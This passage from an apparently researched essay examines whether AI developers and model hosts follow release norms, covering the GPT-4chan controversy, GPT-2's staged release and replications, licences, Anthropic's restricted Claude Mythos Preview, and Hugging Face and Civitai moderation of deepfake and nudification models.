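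The demand for a concrete instance of harm is a poor test of whether the bots did any damage. The board is anonymous, and a reader whom 30,000 extra posts had made slightly more hateful would be almost impossible to identify, so there would probably be no known victim even if the bots had done damage.

It also doesn't answer the complaint about consent. People who take part in an experiment without knowing it have a grievance even if it doesn't harm them, which is why ethics boards ask about consent as well as risk. When Oakden-Rayner raised the experiment on the model's page, Kilcher replied that it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. That was a reasonable reply to a host deciding whether to keep the files, but Liang and Reich were condemning the experiment. They had said almost nothing about the weights, which were the subject of Kilcher's best arguments.

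Kilcher also argued that the model was useful for research. It did slightly better than GPT-3 and GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov pointed out that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so fine-tuning GPT-J on meaningless text might have raised its score as well. Kilcher later said he had meant to expose a flaw in the benchmark. Vee considers that a legitimate contribution, though the critics she cites thought he could have made it without releasing the model.

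### Three hundred and sixty against one

Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, opposed both the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan and the statement condemning it. He said that a condemnation letter against one independent researcher smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" and that there must be more civil and practical approaches.

The signatories did have more professional power than Kilcher. Many of them ran laboratories, taught at famous universities or worked for companies that he or his viewers might one day want to join. Kilcher had also told Hugging Face that he would accept almost any condition, so a private conversation might have worked. By 21 June a letter could no longer prevent any harm from the bots, so nobody can defend it as an emergency measure. But Kilcher had a large audience of his own and had chosen to make the affair public. He also belonged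 to no institution that could have reviewed the experiment or disciplined him afterwards, so public criticism was one of the few available responses.

Liang and Reich justified the condemnation in its text by saying that the AI community had no norms for deploying language models, but that its members still had to condemn clearly irresponsible practices. Their argument works better if they were enforcing an older rule, since otherwise they may seem to be blaming someone for breaking a rule that they admitted did not exist. Vee notes that the deception violated standard guidelines for university research. On that reading, the signatories were applying a familiar rule about experiments on people to someone whom no ethics board supervised. That reading would also explain why they picked an extreme case, since researchers who could not agree on this one would hardly agree on a subtler one.

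Vee questions whether there is an "AI community" at all. She describes the statement as a couple of hundred credentialed researchers addressing thousands, perhaps millions, of enthusiasts who work with free tools. For Bicchieri, a norm depends on what people believe others in their own group do and expect. The signatures were good evidence of what professors and laboratory staff expect, but they gave hobbyists little evidence about other hobbyists, who in some places seemed to approve of the project. According to Kurenkov, users of Reddit's machine-learning forum and Hacker News generally liked it, while those on Hugging Face and the forum LessWrong were mostly critical.

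The criticism may also have given Kilcher some of what he wanted. Kurenkov read the public messages on Kilcher's Discord server and found that Kilcher had partly expected a hostile reaction, particularly from AI ethics researchers. By mid-June the video had 143,000 views and was his fifth most popular, though he earned no advertising money from it. On 7 June he tweeted that the ethicists were just mad that he had "Rick rolled" them, a reference to a well-known internet prank. Kurenkov, who later signed the statement, worried that Kilcher and his fans would see the criticism as an attempt to cancel him and would stop listening.

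The removal annoyed some people enough to act. One user wrote that he had copied the model because he thought Hugging Face should have allowed it. A Californian company later announced in the same forum that it would keep backups of models that others might consider inappropriate.

Oakden-Rayner suffered the most. By 9 June, 12 days before the statement, she was receiving transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. The statement hadn't yet been published, so they were a reaction to her own criticism, not to the statement. Her experience also supports collective letters in a way that Tran's objection leaves out, because people who sign together don't have to be sole accusers. But the people who speak first need that protection most, and the statement came too late to protect Oakden-Rayner.

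### Later models trained on 4chan

If the condemnation had established a norm, later developers of similar models should have behaved differently from Kilcher. Some did.

The clearest example is frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a re-implementation of GPT-4chan that uses the same /pol/ data and a newer base model. Its developers keep it behind a gate on Hugging Face and give access case by case to researchers, institutions and safety teams. Users may not post the model's output in public or show it to anyone who has not agreed to see it. These terms combine the gate Oakden-Rayner asked for with the rule Liang and Reich proposed. Hugging Face had also softened its position in practice, since in 2022 it had concluded that no gate was good enough for a model of this kind. However, the developers also invite visitors to try the model on a public website, so the gate covers only the weights.

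The Yotsuba developers also repeated Kilcher's truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, and got the opposite result. Their model scored 48.5, while the base model scored 56.3. The two projects started from different models, but the result makes it hard to argue that 4chan text reliably makes a model more truthful.

Other developers were less careful. In about early 2025, v2ray released two models on Hugging Face that were trained on posts from several 4chan boards. The announcement, *GPT4chan Series Release*, asks people to use them only for research and to moderate the responses before posting them online. But v2ray released the smaller model, *GPT4chan-8B*, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The training data left out /pol/, though v2ray doesn't say why. By 2026 some developers were using 4chan data as a selling point. The model card for *Assistant Pepe 70B* advertises next to no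 censorship and links the model's strong test results to its training on 4chan.

Developers may have held back for a while after GPT-4chan. v2ray's stated motive was that nobody had seriously fine-tuned a model on 4chan data for a long time afterward. The condemnation could have discouraged people, but so could Hugging Face's block, which was a more practical obstacle to sharing a model there. Or perhaps few people wanted such a model. Both v2ray and the Yotsuba developers mention GPT-4chan but not the statement condemning it.

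Kilcher does not seem to have become an outcast. His Hugging Face profile still lists the blocked model and his membership of OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot.

Meanwhile, academic researchers kept training models on toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a language model on some 4chan data might make it easier to detoxify afterwards. They trained small models, each with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of clean web text plus a varying amount of /pol/ posts, from none to a quarter of the total. They scored the toxicity of each model's writing from 0 to 100, with and without steering its internal activity away from toxicity as it wrote.

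Before steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4. After weak steering, it was much less toxic, scoring 16.3 against 36.3. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of toxic text forms a more distinct internal representation of it, which is easier to suppress without damaging anything else. The benefit shrank when they used more than 10% 4chan data, and it may not carry over to much larger models.

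This is the kind of work that Liang and Reich had said could be reasonable. Li and colleagues tested the models on standard sets of prompts and did not deploy them on a forum. Their one-sentence statement on the paper's social impact says that reducing toxic output has natural benefits for society. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in the field, accepted the paper for 2025. The controversy over GPT-4chan had evidently not put 4chan data off limits, as it might have if everyone had read the condemnation the way AI Business did. But the paper cites neither Kilcher nor the condemnation, and researchers were doing similar work before 2022, so the paper's careful design is weak evidence that the condemnation changed anything.

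## Have developers followed norms about what to release?

When Liang and Reich condemned GPT-4chan, they admitted that the AI community had no agreed norms for deploying language models. Others had been trying to establish such norms since 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2. It is hard to tell whether these attempts worked, because a developer that withholds a model may be protecting its income or trying to prevent misuse rather than following a norm. These motives are easier to separate when the proposed norm conflicts with the developer's commercial interest.

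### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI used to publish its work routinely. At its founding in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*), and anyone could download its first language model, GPT-1. But on 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the trained GPT-2 model because of concerns about malicious uses. It published a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

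OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It expected larger versions to be better at this, so it released four versions in order, from the fewest parameters, or weights, to the most. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three largest versions out of 10.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility |
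|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added little credibility, which OpenAI gave as one reason for releasing the largest version.

Four institutions, including Cornell, studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public could download them. Some partners signed a non-commercial agreement and received the model, while others could only generate text from it through a secure interface. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists, which showed that extremists could do the same. OpenAI built a program that recognised GPT-2's text about 95% of the time, but didn't consider this accurate enough to rely on alone.

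OpenAI also watched public websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation and abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that some users had discussed misusing GPT-2, but few had concrete plans and none seemed to have the skills to carry them out. Interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that media attention after the February announcement had caused the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have briefly drawn attention to ways of misusing the model. OpenAI could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals this way.

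Many critics in the press and on Twitter called the decision a publicity stunt. Others attacked OpenAI's reasoning. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching organisation fast.ai published a day after the announcement, included a case for releasing the model. OpenAI had said it was worried about abusive text "at scale", but had not said how large a scale it meant, and it admitted it was unsure the decision was right. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* objected that OpenAI had illustrated the danger with a few stories it had picked itself, including one about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

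The lack of visible misuse could mean that OpenAI exaggerated the danger, or that the delay gave people time to prepare. Exaggeration seems more likely for GPT-2 itself, because another team had put a model of the same size online in August, and OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse in November.

By then OpenAI could protect very little by waiting. It acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. OpenAI seems to have wanted to establish a norm. Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for the delay, since OpenAI released the whole model in the end.

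Several other developers also limited their releases in 2019. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first held back the larger versions of GROVER, a model that writes fake news and helps to detect it. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and pointed out that this matched the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. AI21's explanation is the best sign that developers were basing their limits on each other's, as a norm requires. But most of what is known about these decisions comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that its experiment had caught on.

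### Two students who published and one who didn't

In August 2019 OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a version with 1.5 billion parameters. Two replication attempts are well documented, and they ended differently.

Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced his replication on 6 June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to publish the largest version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project, using free computing power from Google. A week later he announced that he would not publish it.

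Staff at OpenAI had talked to Leahy for an hour without persuading him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, then convinced him that the decision mattered beyond GPT-2, because someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers needed to be used to waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern.

Leahy had also learned that his copy was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He wrote that this made him more inclined to publish, since the model was no longer much of a threat, and that holding it back was mostly symbolic. His decision therefore protected nobody directly, but it is still fairly good evidence that an argument about norms can change a developer's mind, because he had no money at stake and no longer thought the model dangerous. However, he may also have withheld it because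 he was embarrassed by its quality, or flattered that people at well-known organisations took him seriously. He had also already published a smaller model of his own, which was slightly larger than OpenAI's second version and was the largest GPT-2 model publicly available at the time.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their replication later in August, after OpenAI had released the third version of GPT-2. They and their colleagues explained why in *OpenGPT-2*. OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, but neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted GROVER's code and used about $50,000 worth of computing power, which Google also provided. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed models like GPT-2 to detect the text such models generate.

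The Brown students tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators with technical questions, but never got through. Comparing the two projects can't show whether Leahy held back because OpenAI talked to him and the students published because it didn't. The conversation with OpenAI had not convinced Leahy, and the students had other reasons to publish. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried. By the time they published, OpenAI had also released a model half the size, which reduced the value of holding back.

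Still, the order of events illustrates the unilateralist's curse. If six groups can publish a model and each has an independent 15% chance of doing so, there is a 62% chance that at least one will. OpenAI's norm may have influenced most of the people who replicated GPT-2, but a full-size model still appeared online after about six months. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that OpenAI had mostly failed to find out how far other replications had got, partly because researchers keep unpublished work private. They recommended that laboratories set up ways to talk to each other before publishing.

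### Salesforce publishes a larger model

In September 2019 the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding. Users could steer CTRL by placing labels called control codes, such as "Reviews" or "Horror", before the text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) called it the largest publicly released language model to date.

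Keskar and colleagues had considered the risks and rejected OpenAI's approach, citing historical evidence that scientists' voluntary moratoriums had been inadequate for technologies with many uses. They asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, to review the release in advance. The researchers also imagined ways people might misuse the model, and published some of the questions they had discussed. They attached a code of conduct, which they acknowledged had "no legal force", and asked users to email them about what they were building.

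Solaiman and colleagues cited Salesforce's CTRL among the signs that other laboratories were becoming more careful. Salesforce followed the norm if it was to consider harm before publishing, but broke it if it was to withhold large models. A developer can follow a procedural norm without changing its plans, and Keskar and colleagues mention no changes requested by the experts in their account of the review.

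The review may have made the release safer in ways that Salesforce didn't describe. But it is much stronger evidence that Salesforce accepted a duty to consult than that consulting changed what it published. The request for emails was also a modest safeguard, because someone planning to misuse the model had no reason to send one.

### Written guidance

The Partnership on AI spent two years consulting researchers before it published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It made six recommendations:

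- Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible harms and the computing power it used.
- They should make discussion of such harms a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review possible harms earlier in a project.
- They should commend researchers who identify harms.
- Conferences and journals should consider possible harms in peer review.
- They should set up a separate review process for risky papers.

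The Partnership on AI admitted that researchers disagreed about nearly all of this. Some thought their job was to advance science and that the consequences weren't their responsibility. Others felt responsible but didn't know what to do. Conferences were in the best position to enforce the recommendations because they can reject papers. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had already required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, and it introduced a checklist in 2021. But a developer can put a model online without submitting a paper, so the recommendations were weakest for these releases, which are the hardest to reverse.

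In October 2023 the Partnership on AI published *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for developers. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The developer chooses a type of model and a type of release on a website and receives a list of recommended practices. For the most advanced models, the Partnership recommended starting with staged rollouts and restricted access, and considering open release only once the developer was confident that it could manage the risks.

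The Partnership on AI developed this guidance with over 40 institutions, and experts from Meta and Microsoft took part. Meta nevertheless published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time, in July 2024. Whether this went against the guidance depends on whether the model counted as "frontier". One criterion is whether it enables "significantly more advanced capabilities" than existing models, which the developer judges for itself. Meta could reasonably judge that it did not, since companies such as OpenAI already offered comparable models. The guidance therefore restrains developers close behind the leaders the least, even though publishing such a model's weights may give many more people a capability that was previously available only through hosted services.

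### The review board

Liang and colleagues had proposed a different way to develop norms in May 2022. They thought researchers would find it easier to judge particular requests than to agree on general principles, so they suggested a Foundation Models Review Board. It would use their four questions about what to release, to whom, when and how, and would work in five steps:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it would like to see.
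2. A researcher submits a short proposal, with the access needed and a plan for managing risks.
3. At least three members of the board, including the developer, review the proposal.
4. The board makes a recommendation, and the developer decides whether to approve, reject or defer the proposal.
5. If the developer approves it, the researcher receives access.

The developer could ignore the board, but this would be public knowledge. Liang and colleagues hoped that norms would emerge from a series of such decisions, much as common law develops from judges' rulings. They also proposed that access should widen only under certain conditions, such as the model having passed a safety test and outsiders having had time to analyse it.

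Apparently no one set up the board, at least in the months when interest was greatest. Solaiman reviewed the field nine months later and credited the proposal with making space for discussion, but found that the discussion still had no default convener.

Even a working board would have left large gaps. Liang and colleagues limited it to research access, excluding commercial products and other deployments to end users, so it could not have ruled on Kilcher's bots. Developers like EleutherAI, which let anyone download their models, would have had no applications for it to review. The board would have been most useful to developers that already restricted access, but they would have had to give up some control over their decisions and wait for reviewers. Few companies seem to have thought that the advice and public trust they would gain were enough to justify this.

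### Licences and a pledge by protein designers

A behavioural-use licence lets people use a model on condition that they don't use it for certain purposes, such as harassment or unlawful surveillance. Salesforce based its code of conduct for CTRL on two such licences but did not make the code binding. The makers of Stable Diffusion went further in 2022 and put restrictions on use into the model's licence. The Partnership on AI later recommended behavioural-use licences for openly released models with narrow uses, as an addition to its minimum practices.

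Many developers have adopted licences that restrict how their models may be used. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff et al., 2024) estimated that around 40,000 repositories of software and models had such a licence by the end of 2023. This probably overstates how many developers made a considered choice, because Stable Diffusion's licence requires anyone who shares an altered version to pass the restrictions on. Adoption is also weak evidence of compliance, which developers can rarely check once people have downloaded a model. The licences are unlikely to deter someone who intends to commit fraud, and they probably have most effect on companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect.

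Scientists who use AI to design proteins chose a rule that is easier to apply. In March 2024, more than 90 of them signed *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design* because they feared that someone could use their methods to design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. They promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes the molecule, which usually requires ordering DNA. The signatories did not promise to withhold their models.

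Like the Chinese families who renounced footbinding, these scientists made promises about their own conduct. Their promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders was easy to keep, because many large suppliers already did so. A signatory who buys from one of them may therefore be doing only what they did before. Outsiders can't easily check whether signatories keep the promise, because laboratories don't normally publish their orders. The pledge may do more good by steering business away from suppliers that don't screen, but only if enough customers join. It doesn't stop someone who hasn't signed from downloading an open model and ordering from one of those suppliers.

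### What developers did with their weights

For a few years after GPT-2, large developers became more secretive. Solaiman plotted how developers first released prominent generative models between 2018 and 2022. Most of the models released before GPT-2's staged release were open, and closed or limited access became more common afterwards. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters generally remained more open, while large companies tended to keep their most powerful models closed.

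Companies following OpenAI's norm would have done this, but so would companies that had found something to sell. OpenAI gave away GPT-2 after nine months of looking for misuse, but it never published GPT-3's weights and instead charged customers for access through an API. Either a wish to prevent harm or the income could explain why it treated the more capable model differently. Björkegren reports that some observers noticed at the time that secrecy began when models became economically useful.

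Hosted access lets a developer block abusive customers and charge the others, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it even if they cared nothing for norms. Its spread is therefore weak evidence that norms work. OpenAI's early example may still have influenced others by making it respectable for a laboratory to announce a result without publishing the model.

Open release then recovered. Meta offered its language model Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. Meta first tried to get the copies taken down, but in July it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek also released open-weight models. The Partnership on AI reported that 65.7% of the 149 foundation models released in 2023 were open, up from 33.3% in 2021. According to Björkegren,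 the number of open-weight models and the number of organisations making them have grown faster since 2023 than the equivalent numbers for closed models.

These figures count every model equally, but the open ones tended to be less capable. In Björkegren's own sample of 47 major releases from late 2022 to 2025, the 23 open models were on average further behind the best available than the 24 closed ones. Google and OpenAI keep their leading models closed but have released weaker ones openly, as Gemma and gpt-oss. That might reflect a shared norm of opening only models that are safe enough, but companies could equally be giving away models that don't compete with their main products.

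The two explanations imply different behavior from companies that are behind. A general norm of caution should restrain them once their models become powerful. Commercial interest should often push them to release, because free weights attract developers who would otherwise pay a rival. Björkegren cites studies in which open models cost 70–90% less to use than closed ones of similar ability. So far most challengers have behaved as the commercial explanation predicts. Some also believe that openness spreads the benefits of AI and prevents a few companies from controlling it, so they are following a norm too, though it conflicts with OpenAI's.

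### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, but restricted it even though it could have sold access to it. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote in the system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities.

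Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The model's 244-page system card was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the decision to restrict access a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

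The security explanation for restricting Claude Mythos is strong. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it was guessing how people might misuse the model, but Anthropic could point to actual software flaws that needed fixing. Willison (2026), an independent developer with no part in the programme, agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic also gave up sales of the model to most of its customers and committed $100 million in free use.

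Anthropic also had commercial reasons for limiting the release. Its partners were some of the world's largest technology companies, and they gained early experience with an Anthropic product. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows that Amazon offered the model on its cloud platform the same day, though only to approved users. News that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for its developer, as OpenAI's critics pointed out in 2019. These benefits probably made the decision easier, but a company interested only in revenue would have had little reason to exclude most of its paying customers.

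There is less evidence that Anthropic was following a norm. It restricted Mythos Preview before any rival had restricted a general-purpose model of this kind, and it could not know whether others would. It seems more likely that the company acted on its own judgement, perhaps hoping to set an example.

A week later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests from security professionals. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised access for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described this as a direct response to Anthropic, which had admitted only 11 organisations. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), however, OpenAI had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, so it had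 not copied the idea of vetting users. The two companies had probably noticed the same danger independently.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about what to restrict. In late April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that security tests suggested it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), dated 7 May, OpenAI reserved only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version with fewer safeguards, for vetted defenders. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public entirely, while OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary customers from misusing a similar model. If those safeguards were weak, Anthropic's restraint gave software companies little more than two weeks of extra time.

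Anthropic later adopted much the same arrangement. The AI vendor WaveSpeedAI quotes it as saying that its eventual goal was for users to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved users. According to the unofficial website mythos.one, the two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older, less capable model.

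By the summer of 2026 the two companies were therefore releasing models in a similar way, giving the public a version with safeguards and vetted specialists a version with fewer. This practice may become a norm that customers and governments expect. But these companies give up relatively little by following it, because they run their models on their own servers and can sell both versions. Developers of open-weight models can't do the same, because users can remove the safeguards. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai could give its security partners only a two-week head start before everyone had the same model.

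## Do the sites that host models enforce norms?

Many people publish models under pseudonyms and may never hear of a condemnation or care about it. But they still need a place to put their files where others can find them, so a host can apply a norm to thousands of people who feel no pressure from researchers. Hugging Face, the largest host, held over 2.9 million models in July 2026 (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). Models that make sexual images of real people are a good test of whether hosts enforce norms, because the main hosts' rules already forbid such images.

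### What a host can do

Hugging Face had no content policy when it opened its model-sharing service, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how it adopted one. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, required content to be lawful and not misleading, and let the company remove anything that concerned it. In August 2022, two months after blocking GPT-4chan, Hugging Face published a fuller policy that gave clear guidelines for comments but left models and datasets to "public discussion" without stated principles. The company did not publish a list of restricted content that also covered models until June 2023. The list included sexual content created without the explicit consent of the people it shows. Gorwa and Veale connect the new policy to the GPT-4chan controversy, so criticism of the model probably contributed to a formal rule as well as to the model's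 removal.

A host can also act without removing a model. It can make the model harder to find or switch off its online demo, which stops people who can't run the model themselves from using it. Hugging Face also lets uploaders restrict access to their own models, but someone who shares tools for sexual deepfakes is unlikely to do so.

Hosts have the most control over models that run on their own computers. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", web pages where visitors can use a model without installing anything. It can shut down a Space at any time.

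### Why models are hard to judge

A moderator can look at a photograph and see what is wrong with it, but a model's weights are only numbers. Gorwa and Veale point out that a model can contain forbidden content, because it may reproduce parts of its training data. Researchers found that GPT-J, the model Kilcher fine-tuned, had memorised at least 1% of its data. The greater difficulty is that a model is also a tool, and people can use the same tool for harmful and legitimate purposes. A host could decide what to restrict by considering:

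- **intended use**, which it can often infer from a model's name and description
- **realised use**, meaning what people have actually done with the model
- **potential use**, meaning what the model could do and how much harm that would cause

A host can base its rules on a model's intended, realised or potential use, which Gorwa and Veale compare to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is the easiest to check, but an uploader can hide it by writing a bland description. To judge realised use, the host has to find out what happens outside its site, often after someone has been hurt. A rule about potential use would cover more harmful models than the other two, but applying it strictly would also mean removing many ordinary image generators, since a model that can draw people can often draw them naked.

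Hosts don't always apply their rules evenly either. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* that Hugging Face had deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. A Hugging Face co-founder cited the underlying software's terms, which ban political uses, and the company's own rule against impersonation without consent. Comparable models of Joe Biden stayed up. Users who notice this may conclude that enforcement depends on who complains.

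### Civitai bans models of real people

Most models that imitate a particular person are small files called LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which adjust an existing image generator to draw that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found such models on both Hugging Face and Civitai despite the sites' terms. Making one took only about 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes.

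Civitai, which specialises in image generators, was the centre of this activity. Its policies prohibited explicit deepfakes, but some users openly requested them anyway, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), which studied the rewards that users offered each other for making models.

Journalists put pressure on Civitai long before it banned these models. In December 2023 the technology news site 404 Media reported that OctoML, the company that generated images for Civitai, knew that some of them "could be categorized as child pornography". Civitai added filters the same day, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reported that OctoML at first meant to keep Civitai as a customer but dropped it within days.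 Civitai looked for another supplier and kept operating. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* found that 80% of the images on the site were sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" by December 2024, up from 41% in January 2023. Many of these images presumably showed fictional people, but the study also found a significant number of models that imitated real people, many of them women in public professions.

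Payment companies achieved much more. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that, under pressure from them, Civitai first stopped people earning money from content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find. Civitai still lost its card payments. From 23 May 2025, users could no longer buy memberships or the site's currency by credit card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners" and said that Civitai had to finish the removal that week.

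Civitai's deletions are unusually good evidence that outside pressure changed a host's behaviour, even though companies sometimes blame outsiders for unpopular decisions and Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. The site had lost its card processor, and it was deleting content that its users wanted, by a deadline that someone else had set.

The ban made no exceptions for legitimate uses, so moderators no longer had to guess what a model was for. It covered every real person in every context, including innocent pictures, and Civitai therefore also deleted two models of Vladimir Putin that people might have wanted for satire. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, pointed out that the rule is still hard to apply to people who aren't famous, because moderators won't recognise them.

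### Five thousand models reappear

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. A reporter used their list to trace over 5,000 of these to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025). Civitai had given uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Hundreds of people on the chat service Discord used that time to copy models, and some shared a program that uploaded them to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up links to the copies of deleted models.

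Roughly a tenth of the deleted models were back online within two months. The true share may be higher, since the reporter could not count copies on other sites or private computers. The ban still made most of these models harder to get, and according to Maiberg, the archivists had failed to save many thousands of them. People also had fewer places to share new models. Many Civitai users had moved to a rival, Tensor.Art, but 404 Media (2025) reported in July that payment processors had pushed Tensor.Art into restricting pornographic and celebrity models as well.

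In 2024 several Hugging Face executives wrote in Teen Vogue that deepfake pornography was a "massively harmful practice". But the company's policy didn't explicitly forbid models of real people, and bland names hid what many of the files were for. Hugging Face did not respond when 404 Media asked what it would do about the files.

A week later, the AI publication Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of specific pages. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company then removed only some of the models. One that stayed up generated videos of an actress, and its description referred to a film released when she was 15. The company did not ban the most prolific uploaders, who had many similar models that weren't on the list. Its head of communications said staff were always working to identify such content, and invited people to report it.

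The difficulty of judging a general-purpose tool doesn't explain this response. Many of the models that Transformer found had explicit filenames and were made for BigLust, a pornographic image generator. A moderator could have recognised their intended use without running them.

Transformer checked again in June 2026 and reported in *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* that some of the earlier models were gone, but most of the uploaders still had accounts. One user was offering more than a dozen tools for making nude images of public figures, including members of Congress. Hugging Face removes little beyond the pages that journalists list, so outsiders have to do the searching, and uploaders can replace a model much faster than a journalist can find it.

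### Tools that can undress anyone

By 2026 people who wanted such images often didn't need a model of a particular person, because an image-editing model can alter any photograph the user supplies. Bouchaud and Semenzin studied these editing models for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology companies, and published their results on 28 July 2026.

Bouchaud and Semenzin took up to 100 of the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking their outputs, and none checked users' requests. They then gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word request for a topless version, and seven complied.

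To find out what people asked for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request but returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample.

Of these requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 61% of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture. Women made up 95% of those people, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognisable, so a ban on models of celebrities would have stopped almost none of the requests.

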